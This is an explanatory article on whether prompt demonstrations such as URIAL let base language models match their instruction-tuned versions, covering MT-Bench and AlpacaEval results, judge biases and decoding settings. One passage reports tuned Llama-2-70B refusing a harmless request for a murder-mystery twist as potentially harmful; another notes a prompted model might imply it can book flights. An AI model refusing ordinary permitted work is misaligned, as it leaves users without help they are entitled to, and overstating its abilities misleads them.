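# Can more or better examples in the prompt make a base language model match its instruction-tuned version?

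## Base models, tuned models and the gap between them

A base language model is a neural network that has been trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on a very large body of text, but not yet trained to act as an assistant. A tuned model is the same network after further training on questions with good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers. Most people know tuned models as chatbots. A user can also get a base model to behave like an assistant, without changing the model, by putting a few example questions and answers before the real question. The answers are usually worse than the tuned model's, and since 2023 several research groups have studied how much of that difference more or better examples can remove.

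When a base model is given only a question, it continues the text, and an answer is just one plausible continuation. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, points out that web pages often list a question among related questions with no reply, so a model that learned from such pages may produce more questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, say that untuned models tend to repeat the question, make up extra questions, add background to it, or answer it in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

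In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. It answered poorly, giving "Increasing the money supply" as its first example and repeating it in the other two with a lower discount rate added. Vicuna-13B, which the same group had made by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on conversations, wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. On MT-Bench, the group's own benchmark, which runs from 1 to 10, LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 and Vicuna-13B scored 6.39. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were much closer, at 47.0 and 52.1. A smaller Vicuna, fine-tuned on only about 3,000 conversations, scored 5.95 on MT-Bench against 2.74 for its base model, but only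 about two points higher than the base model on MMLU.

### What the further training changes

Instruction fine-tuning updates a model's weights on pairs of questions and answers. Preference training comes after it and uses judgments about which of several answers is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out a well-known version of the procedure when they turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

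1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give each answer a number r, such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B).
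3. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the fine-tuned model to raise the reward model's number, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

Tuning changed more than the style of the answers. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably than GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where the output should use only information from the input, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

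### Demonstrations in the prompt

A demonstration is an example question with its answer, placed in the prompt. When demonstrations change a model's behaviour with no change to its weights, researchers speak of in-context learning. Using it to make a base model behave as an assistant is in-context alignment. Here is a short invented prompt with two demonstrations and a new question:

| | Question | Answer |
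|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn? | Good question! Leaves lose their green chlorophyll as the days shorten, and yellow pigments that were already there become visible. |
| Second demonstration | How long should I boil an egg? | Happy to help. About six minutes gives a soft yolk, and about ten gives a firm one. |
| New question | How do I get rust off an iron pan? | (empty: the model continues from here) |

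The model receives all this as one run of text, with a label before each question and each answer. Since every question so far is followed by a direct and friendly answer, the most likely continuation is another such answer. The model won't necessarily stop there, so Han cut off its output as soon as it started a new question. With about nine demonstrations per prompt, the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 beat an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, in 78.4% of comparisons, up from 11.4% with no demonstrations. Meta's tuned version of the same size won 84.1%. GPT-4 judged all the comparisons.

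The same text can serve as demonstrations in a prompt or as fine-tuning data, but it affects the model differently in each case. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains that fine-tuning on a text C shifts P(X), the model's overall probability distribution over text, towards C, while prompting leaves P(X) unchanged and uses P(X|C), the probability of a continuation X given that C has just appeared. In the paper's example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not do so at the start of a new text, although it will recognize the counting pattern if the sequence continues.

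A prompt full of good answers therefore stands in for the first of the three steps above, but it has no obvious counterpart to the rankings, which also show what a bad answer looks like. The prompt must also fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Recent windows hold hundreds of demonstrations, but *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that scores level off long before the window is full.

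### The prompted base model as a control

In-context alignment is attractive in practice because it needs no training run. It is also useful in research, where the prompted base model serves as a control for testing whether tuning gave a model an ability, such as planning a trip or explaining a theorem. If the base model can do the same thing after reading a handful of examples, the ability was already present before tuning. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, because a different prompt might have worked.

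*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the source of much of the interest in such controls. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and alignment then teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use when responding to users.

If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human raters judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Lin and colleagues used only a prompt, URIAL, which consists of a set of rules and three fixed demonstrations, and left the model's weights unchanged.

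Neither result settles the question. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only a certain degree of alignment by superficial means, and leave open how much of what tuning teaches is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis doesn't precisely define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that its supporters cite different facts as evidence: that few training examples suffice, that few parameters need to change, or that a prompt is enough. The prompting experiments bear directly on the last of these, and have the advantage of a simple test, which is whether the prompted base model scores as well as the tuned one.

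Researchers were comparing prompted base models with tuned models before the hypothesis was proposed. In 2021 Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, wrote a prompt of 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words long, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before the team had built any tests. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompt also improved the models' choices on questions about harm. The team regarded the prompt as a useful baseline with clear limits, because a prompted model might only imitate the honest-seeming characters in its training data, for example by implying that it could book a flight.

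Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a prompted base model, GPT-3. Two of them each spent an hour looking for text that would put GPT-3 into "an instruction-following mode", and they used the text that earned the highest reward-model score. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the winning prompt 71 ± 4% of the time. The prompt therefore cut InstructGPT's lead over parity (50%) from 35 points to 21. It also brought GPT-3 roughly level with versions fine-tuned on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks. The test was probably somewhat unfair to GPT-3, as the researchers acknowledge, because the test questions came from people who were using earlier InstructGPT models.

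### How a judge model scores the answers

Human raters are slow and expensive, and most of the later experiments use a strong language model in their place. Two benchmarks recur.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge, originally GPT-4, reads each answer, writes a short explanation and gives a rating from 1 to 10. A model's score is the average rating of its 160 answers, though researchers often report first and second turns separately. On first turns, GPT-4's ratings agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where neither side called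 a tie, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, agreement falls to 60% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 single-turn instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer to each instruction with its own and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model as good as GPT-4 Turbo would get 50%.

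Judges of this kind tend to like long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term represents the model's quality, the instruction term represents the instruction's difficulty, and the length term represents the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length term to zero estimates the model's win rate if its answers were as long as the baseline's. After this correction, the same trick moved GPT-4 Turbo's score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected score also ranks models more like human voters do. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between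 anonymous answers, is 0.98, up from 0.94 before the correction. Length can still affect the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's score ranged from 23% to 29% as its target length varied.

MT-Bench has no such correction, and its judge prompt lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to reward. In one crude test, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in other words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in only 8.7% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude did so in 91.3%. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the bias towards length varies between model families, so we may learn little about one judge by testing another.

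Style is harder to correct for than length, and it matters more here. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a confident, authoritative tone among the things that judges reward even when the content is wrong. Demonstrations that open warmly, set out numbered points and close with a summary could therefore raise a base model's score without making its answers more correct. Style may also inflate the tuned model's score, since it was trained towards answers that people like. Judges also make mistakes about content. With its default prompt, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution.

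The scores are also noisy, so a difference of about 0.1 between two prompts is weak evidence that one is better. With 80 questions, changing one first-turn answer's rating from 1 to 9 shifts the first-turn average by 0.1. Zhao and colleagues report both 6.61 and 6.52 for what appears to be the same untuned model with the same settings, and they attribute small differences of this kind to the judge.

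### The share of the gap closed

A raw score does not tell us how far a prompt has brought a base model towards its tuned version. For that we can use a simple ratio:

share of the gap closed = (prompted score − unprompted base score) ÷ (tuned score − unprompted base score)

Suppose a base model scores 4.0 without examples and 6.4 with them, and the tuned model scores 8.0. The examples have closed 2.4 points of the 4.0-point gap, or 60%. A result of 0% would mean the examples didn't change the score, and 100% would mean the prompted base model matched the tuned model's score.

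The ratio is sensitive to the unprompted score, which depends on the decoding settings as well as the model. These settings are the rules for picking each next token from the model's probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues found that a base model's score varies a good deal with them. When they always took the most likely token and penalised repetition, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. In the invented case above, if better settings raised the unprompted score from 4.0 to 6.0 and left the other two scores unchanged, the share would drop from 60% to 20%, even though the prompted model's answers would be as good as before.

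## Three fixed examples compared with official instruction tuning

URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment) is a 671-word block of text that Lin and colleagues placed before every question they put to a base model. It consists of eight sentences of rules followed by three demonstrations. Because the text never changes, a computer can process it once and reuse the result for every later question, which limits the extra computation needed for the longer prompt.

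### The prompt part by part

The rules are adapted from the standing instructions that accompany the tuned version of Llama 2. They first describe the layout, a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, with questions under one heading and answers under another. They then describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, and call for well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone. The last two sentences forbid harmful, false or illegal content and allow the assistant to decline controversial topics.

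The demonstrations all open with a greeting and end with a friendly closing line. Two of the three have a numbered list in between.

| Question | Opening | Main part | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the best way to torture a friend who stole my money? | A greeting, sympathy and a refusal | Advice to talk to someone trusted and to report any crime to the authorities | A reminder that violence has serious consequences, and "I hope it helps!" |
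| How does a detective get a suspect to confess without violating their rights? | A greeting and a sentence about staying within the law | Six numbered techniques, each with a short label and an explanation | A warning against intimidation, and an offer to answer more questions |
| What are some common types of renewable energy? | "Hello! Absolutely", and a line introducing the list | Five numbered energy sources, each with a label and a few sentences | A one-sentence summary, and an invitation to ask more |

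Many public collections of questions and answers would answer the energy question with a bare list of sources, such as solar energy and wind energy. Lin and colleagues observed that people often disliked such answers even when they contained no errors, and that ChatGPT and similar models tended to answer in lists, so they rewrote the answers in the style of those models. They also borrowed phrases from their comparison of base and tuned models, which had found that most of the differences were in stylistic words. Their reply to the torture question comforts the user and suggests something constructive, rather than giving a one-line refusal.

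### The original scores

To test the prompt, Lin and colleagues assembled just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 instructions. Of these, 42% came from AlpacaEval, 30% from LIMA, 8% from MT-Bench and 20% from two sets of harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the answers to the 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to the 200 harmful ones on safety. The table gives the average of the six ratings. "Unprompted" means the model received the question between two headings, with no rules or demonstrations.

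| Base model | Unprompted | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

URIAL closed about 91% of the gap between the base model and its tuned version on Llama-2-7B and 105% on Llama-2-70B. Mistral-7B-v0.1 with URIAL also outperformed its tuned version. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning a well-pretrained base model may matter less than people had thought, at least for the kinds of question they tested. They still expected tuning to be necessary for tasks such as coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

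The style of the demonstrations accounts for some of this, though it's hard to say how much. Three demonstrations in the plain style, without URIAL's rules, raised Llama-2-7B's score only from 2.90 to 3.18, while three retrieved for their similarity to each question raised it to 3.72. Once the demonstrations have the right style, which ones are used seems to matter little. Mistral-7B scored 4.64 with a different set of three, compared with 4.63 with the original set. Using eight demonstrations instead of three raised Llama-2-7B's score from 4.33 to 4.37. Its safety rating rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but its other five ratings all fell.

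The comparison with tuned models warrants caution. Three of the six ratings (clarity, depth and engagement) correspond closely to qualities the model is prompted to show. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 4.85 on engagement, above both versions of GPT-4 in the study (4.62 and 4.61), but this does not show that it was the better model. On factuality it scored 4.65, while both versions of GPT-4 scored 4.90. The scale also leaves little room to distinguish strong models, since the two versions of GPT-4 averaged 4.79 and 4.80.

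The developers' recommended standing instructions may also have lowered the tuned models' scores. Lin and colleagues ran the tuned models with these instructions, and acknowledge that they can make a model put safety first. Asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery, the tuned Llama-2-70B declined because murder mysteries might cause harm, and suggested a scavenger hunt instead. The judge gave this reply 1 out of 5 for helpfulness, and gave a 5 to the base model with URIAL, which listed ten twists.

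People who compared answers to a sample of 100 instructions side by side rated most pairs as ties. They preferred Mistral-7B with URIAL 20.0% of the time and its tuned version 8.9%. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 16.5% and 8.4%. These results support the claim that URIAL matched the two tuned models on these questions, but are weaker evidence that it surpassed them.

### The re-test on nine base models

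In 2024, Zhao and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL compared URIAL with official tuning on MT-Bench, whose questions make up only a small part of just-eval-instruct. They covered nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use. They took the URIAL scores for seven models from the URIAL project's code repository, so outsiders' misuse of the method can't explain the less favourable results. They ran URIAL themselves on the other two, GPT-4-Base and Mixtral-8x22B, a large model from Mistral.

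Here are the MT-Bench scores, out of 10, for eight of the pairs:

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
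| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The ninth model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 6.13 over the two turns with URIAL, against 8.00 for its tuned version.

URIAL kept up with instruction tuning on the first turn for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same two on which it had beaten tuning in the original study. It fell behind on the second turn for both, and all nine tuned models scored higher when the two turns were averaged.

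URIAL had matched the tuned models of 2023, but the gap was wide on most newer models because Meta and Mistral had since released better tuned versions. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the tuned model's first-turn score rose by 1.59, while the score with URIAL rose by only 0.10. Between the two versions of Mistral-7B, the tuned score rose by 0.75 and the URIAL score fell by 0.50.

Stronger base models don't always trail their tuned versions by more. Mixtral-8x22B had the highest first-turn score of any model with URIAL, and it trailed its tuned version by only 0.50. Llama-2-7B, the weakest model in the table, trailed by 1.39. Mixtral's good result might come partly from how the researchers generated its answers. In the first version of the paper, they list it as running without the penalty on repeated words that they applied to most of the other base models.

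Zhao and colleagues suggest another reason for the weaker results on newer models. The best demonstrations may depend on a base model's pretraining, and Lin and colleagues chose theirs without any of these newer models. This is plausible, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because URIAL also trailed on Llama-2-7B, which was in the original study.

The second-turn scores are much worse. GPT-4-Base dropped from 7.96 on the first turn to 5.04 on the second, while the tuned GPT-4 stayed at about 9. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is because the prompt contains only single-turn examples. Lin and colleagues had said that URIAL could handle longer conversations, but their evidence was a single four-message chat.

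The two studies also use different prompts. The rules in the version that Zhao and colleagues print as URIAL omit the warnings about harmful content and mention tasks such as planning, role-play, mathematics and coding. This version keeps only the renewable energy question from the set described above. An arithmetic problem about selling clips and a question about deep-frying a turkey replace the detective and stolen money examples, so none of the demonstrations contains a refusal. If anything, this version should suit MT-Bench better, since none of the benchmark's eight categories is about declining harmful requests.

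### Rules against demonstrations

URIAL combines two ways of telling a model what to do, and a good score doesn't reveal which of them is responsible. Zhao and colleagues therefore built the prompt up in stages, with the rules alone, then the rules with one or two demonstrations, then the full prompt. On the base model, they found that these additions helped. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the tuned version, the same additions did harm:

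| Prompt given to the tuned model | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.92 ± 0.08 | 7.18 ± 0.05 |
| Rules only | 7.80 ± 0.07 | 7.15 ± 0.10 |
| Rules and one demonstration | 7.54 ± 0.15 | 6.82 ± 0.34 |
| Rules and two demonstrations | 7.70 ± 0.17 | 6.84 ± 0.21 |
| Full URIAL | 7.58 ± 0.06 | 6.48 ± 0.04 |

The rules alone barely changed the tuned model's scores, and the demonstrations caused most of the drop. A tuned model already behaves as an assistant, so the prompt could add little. The demonstrations seem to have shifted it towards their own, somewhat worse, way of answering. The largest loss, 0.70 points, came on the second turn. Evidently, a prompt made of single exchanges can weaken a model's handling of follow-up questions even when the model was trained for them.

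In Lin and colleagues' tests, the base model Llama-2-70B scored 4.62 on just-eval-instruct when its prompt contained the rules and only the renewable energy demonstration. That is 1.29 points above its unprompted score. The full prompt, with three demonstrations, added 1.41 points, so the rules and one demonstration gave about 91% of the full prompt's gain. The test doesn't show how much the rules would have added alone.

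### Temperature, top-p and repetition penalty

At each step, a language model outputs a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model converts these scores into probabilities and picks a token. The user can adjust how it does this, and three settings matter here.

Temperature, T, makes the choice more or less predictable. The probability of token i with raw score z(i) is

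p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) ÷ the sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all tokens j

If two candidate tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, 88% and 12% at 0.5, and 62% and 38% at 2. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Top-p removes unlikely tokens from consideration. The program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three, and a top-p of 1.0 keeps all four.

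A repetition penalty lowers the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared. With a penalty of 1.15, the program divides a positive score by 1.15, so a repeated token with a score of 10 drops to about 8.7, below a new token with a score of 9. A penalty of 1.0 has no effect. The penalty matters more for base models than for tuned ones, because under greedy decoding base models easily get stuck in loops, where each repetition of a sentence makes the next one more likely. But it could lower a base model's scores on code and mathematics tasks, which require repeating names and numbers exactly.

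Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty of 1.1 for their base models. Zhao and colleagues also decoded greedily, mostly with a penalty of 1.15. They then varied temperature and top-p on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with the penalty on and off, and repeated the test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Answer quality depended on the settings both with and without URIAL. With good settings, the Mistral model without URIAL came within 0.39 points of its score with URIAL.

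Some of what URIAL appears to teach a base model, such as answering once and not rambling, may therefore be available from better decoding.

### An unprompted score of 2.93 or 6.52

The choice of baseline makes a large difference to how much URIAL appears to help in the paper's own results. In the first version by Zhao and colleagues, from May 2024, the unprompted Mistral-7B-v0.2 scores 2.93 on first turns, but in the revised version it scores 6.52. The score with URIAL is 6.99 in both versions.

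A difference of 3.59 points is far too large to be noise from the judge, and it can't come from the model, since the weights are the same. Both versions list the same decoding settings for this model, greedy decoding with a penalty of 1.15. But the second version, from October 2024, added experiments on decoding settings, and its revised conclusion is that these settings alone can make base models reasonably good at following instructions. The most likely explanation is that the researchers obtained the 2.93 with settings other than those they listed, perhaps without the penalty. They may also have presented the question differently, for example without a heading to mark where the answer should begin. The published settings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

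With the tuned model's first-turn score of 8.06, the two baselines give very different shares of the gap closed:

| Unprompted score | Gap to the tuned model | Gain from URIAL | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.93 (first version) | 5.13 | 4.06 | 79% |
| 6.52 (revised) | 1.54 | 0.47 | 31% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, whose revised unprompted score is 6.25, the share is about 35%.

The lower figure better measures what the rules and demonstrations contribute, because it separates their effect from that of decoding and layout. The higher figure is closer to the improvement a user would notice after switching to URIAL from typing questions into a badly configured base model.

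The 31% is a rough estimate. If the prompted and unprompted scores were each off by 0.1 in opposite directions, the share could be as low as 19% or as high as 41%. The scores from the decoding experiments, 6.61 and 7.00, give 27%. All of these values are under half.

MT-Bench may also understate how much the prompt helps. Zhao and colleagues report that URIAL raises Mistral-7B-v0.2's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 2.92% with no demonstrations to 8.09%. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares each answer directly with GPT-4 Turbo's, and a rambling or oddly formatted answer will rarely win, even if it would earn a passable mark when graded by itself. Both win rates are very low, so this result doesn't suggest that URIAL brings the model close to a strong assistant.

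### Base models since 2024

No published study appears to have repeated the nine-model comparison on base models from 2025 or 2026, so the results above describe models that are now two or more generations old. It would be risky to assume that the gap has since grown or shrunk. Better tuning would widen it, as it did between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but newer base models might also make better use of a prompt.

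Lin and colleagues state that their three base models had no tuning on instruction data or human preferences. Anyone repeating the study with a newer model would find this harder to assume. Developers can mix questions and answers into the later stages of pretraining and still call the result a base model, and web pages collected since the release of ChatGPT contain a good deal of chatbot output. A model trained on many such exchanges has already had some of the training that the comparison is meant to exclude.

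Instruction data in pretraining would weaken the base model as a control. If a base model from 2026 matched its tuned version after reading three demonstrations, the result would show that the final tuning stage had added little to the score, but it would no longer show that the ability came from ordinary text. The model could have learned it from thousands of instruction examples in pretraining. The share of the gap closed would also be harder to interpret, because those examples would raise the unprompted score and leave less room for the demonstrations to improve it.

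A high unprompted score does not prove that a base model saw instruction-style text in pretraining. Mistral-7B-v0.2's score rose from 2.93 to 6.52 between two versions of the same paper, with no change to the model's training. To find out whether a base model is a clean control, researchers would need to know what was in its pretraining data, or train one themselves without instruction-style text.

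## Adding up to 250 randomly drawn examples

URIAL's rules and three demonstrations take up about 1,000 tokens, while some base models can process more than 100,000 at once, so the simplest way to try to improve on URIAL is to add more demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues tried this with two base models, and the scores stopped rising after about 10 to 30 demonstrations.

### The scaling runs

Zhao and colleagues gave up to 50 demonstrations to Mistral-7B-v0.2, which has a 32,000-token context window, and up to 250 to Llama-3.1-8B, which has a 128,000-token window. To fit in that window, the 250 demonstrations can average at most about 500 tokens each, or roughly 340 words.

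The demonstrations came from SkillMix, a set of about 4,000 questions and answers written by a language model. The researchers drew them at random, without regard to the question the model had to answer. For each number of demonstrations, they averaged the scores over five random draws to limit the effect of an unusually good or bad set.

One series of prompts put the SkillMix demonstrations first, followed by URIAL's three and then the new question. The other series used only SkillMix demonstrations. The total number of demonstrations was matched across the two series, so a prompt with 50 had either 47 from SkillMix and three from URIAL, or all 50 from SkillMix.

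First-turn scores on MT-Bench rose until the prompt held between 10 and 30 demonstrations, then stayed roughly level up to 250. Llama-3.1-8B's scores dipped slightly after 100. The paper plots the scores but doesn't list them, so the point where they levelled off is approximate.

*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) reports that the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, was still improving between 50 and 70 examples per category when it sorted bank customers' questions, so the flat curve doesn't mean that the model can't use a long prompt.

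Zhao and colleagues also ran the test on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the tuned version of the first model. Its scores fell slightly as they added demonstrations, which is consistent with URIAL's three demonstrations having already hurt its performance.

### AlpacaEval 2.0 from 0 to 50 examples

A small improvement could get lost in MT-Bench's noise. Zhao and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has about ten times as many questions, using SkillMix demonstrations without URIAL's. The table gives the length-corrected win rates, with the spread over three runs:

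| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92% ± 0.0 | 2.99% ± 0.0 |
| 1 | 11.98% ± 0.7 | 8.66% ± 2.7 |
| 3 | 12.50% ± 1.3 | 11.56% ± 0.6 |
| 10 | 14.86% ± 0.4 | 15.11% ± 1.9 |
| 20 | 13.20% ± 0.7 | 15.18% ± 0.8 |
| 30 | 12.45% ± 0.1 | 13.90% ± 0.2 |
| 40 | 12.51% ± 1.3 | 14.95% ± 0.7 |
| 50 | 13.80% ± 0.7 | 15.49% ± 0.8 |

The first demonstration accounts for about three quarters of Mistral's gain from zero to ten demonstrations, and a little under half of Llama's. A single example is enough to show where an answer begins and ends, how long it should be and how to lay it out. The choice of example seems to matter for Llama, whose win rate varied far more between runs with one demonstration than with three.

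To judge the smaller differences, we can treat each spread as a standard deviation. An average of three runs is then uncertain by its spread divided by √3, and a difference between two averages is uncertain by

√(first spread² + second spread²) ÷ √3

Going from three demonstrations to ten raised Mistral's win rate by 2.4 points, for example, with an uncertainty of √(1.3² + 0.4²) ÷ √3, or about 0.8. Here are the main steps for both models, in percentage points:

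| Step | Mistral, change | Mistral, uncertainty | Llama, change | Llama, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | +9.1 | 0.4 | +5.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 to 3 | +0.5 | 0.9 | +2.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 to 10 | +2.4 | 0.8 | +3.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 to 50 | −1.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 1.2 |

With so few runs, a change should be about three times its uncertainty before anyone relies on it. The change from adding the first demonstration is clearly above that threshold. The change from three to ten demonstrations is only just above it, but this is true for both models, so the change is probably real. The change from one to three is too small to rely on for Mistral and uncertain for Llama.

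Scores do not rise steadily beyond ten demonstrations. Mistral's score falls by 2.4 points between 10 and 30, far more than the reported spreads, but it recovers more than half of that loss by 50, so the drop is weak evidence that extra demonstrations do harm. The spread of 0.1 at 30 demonstrations may also understate the real variation, since three runs can easily agree by chance. The best of seven prompt sizes probably owes some of its lead to luck, so ten may not be special.

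The experiment could have missed a slow improvement. For Llama, a true gain of one or two points between 10 and 50 demonstrations would be hard to detect with an uncertainty of 1.2. "Plateau" therefore means that any gain from forty more demonstrations was too small to detect, while the first ten had added about 12 points. Both models also score only about 15%, which is far from matching GPT-4 Turbo.

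### How SkillMix and Evol-Instruct were made

If more demonstrations don't help, better ones might. Zhao and colleagues drew on two main datasets, and they treat SkillMix as a high-quality one.

Each SkillMix example is a question and answer that call for two skills picked at random from a list. A language model proposed the list of skills that matter for following instructions, and a strong model wrote the question and answer. One example combines "developing training programs" with "digital proficiency". The user is planning a course in digital skills for older people at a community centre, and asks what it should cover, which tools to use and what similar programs have done. The answer has seven numbered sections, from a survey of the learners' needs to measuring the results, and recommends particular websites and software.

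Another pair combines analyzing performance metrics with writing review articles. Its question includes a paragraph from a research paper and asks for a comparison of two measures used to evaluate classifiers. The answer again has a heading for each part. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both pairs. Neither answer opens with the greeting that begins each of URIAL's answers.

Evol-Instruct is much larger, with 70,000 pairs of varying complexity. A language model created them by rewriting simple instructions into harder or different ones and then answering them. The dataset is best known for its use in training the WizardLM models. Zhao and colleagues drew all their random examples from it in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, they used SkillMix for most of the experiments and kept Evol-Instruct for some of the scaling runs and a test of data quality.

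### Selecting Evol-Instruct examples by a quality score

Zhao and colleagues did not take Evol-Instruct as it came. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 5, and kept those with at least 4.5. That left over 14,000 pairs, about a fifth of the dataset. They then drew demonstrations at random from these and added them to URIAL's three on Mistral-7B-v0.2:

| Prompt | MT-Bench, first turn | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
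|---|---|---|
| URIAL's three demonstrations | 6.99 | 8.09% |
| URIAL and 17 from Evol-Instruct | 7.22 | 8.43% |
| URIAL and 37 from Evol-Instruct | 7.33 | 7.18% |

On MT-Bench, adding 17 demonstrations raised the score by 0.23 points, and adding 20 more raised it by another 0.11, which is about the size of the noise. The share of the gap closed, measured from the revised unprompted score, rose from 31% with URIAL to 45% and then 53%. This is a useful improvement, though the paper gives no spread for these scores.

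AlpacaEval shows no such improvement. The win rate barely changed with 17 added demonstrations and fell below its starting value with 37. If the longer prompt had made the model better at following instructions in general, scores on both benchmarks should have risen.

The filter may have been too weak to make much difference. It checked only for accuracy, so short, flat or badly organised answers could still pass. GPT-3.5 is also an unreliable grader, as its bias toward padded answers showed. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of using carefully checked answers.

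### SkillMix against Evol-Instruct

The two versions of the paper together allow a rough comparison of the datasets as demonstrations. These are Mistral-7B-v0.2's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Total demonstrations | Evol-Instruct and URIAL's three | SkillMix only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.43% | 13.20% ± 0.7 |
| 40 | 7.18% | 12.51% ± 1.3 |

SkillMix is ahead by about five points at both sizes, far more than its spread. Even one random SkillMix example scored higher (11.98%) than URIAL's three carefully written ones (8.09%). On AlpacaEval, then, the choice of dataset mattered more than going from one demonstration to 50.

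Example quality may not explain all of this. The Evol-Instruct prompts ended with URIAL's three demonstrations, and their scores are close to those of URIAL alone. Those three demonstrations came just before the question and may have set the model's style regardless of the earlier examples. If so, the table compares SkillMix with URIAL as much as with Evol-Instruct.

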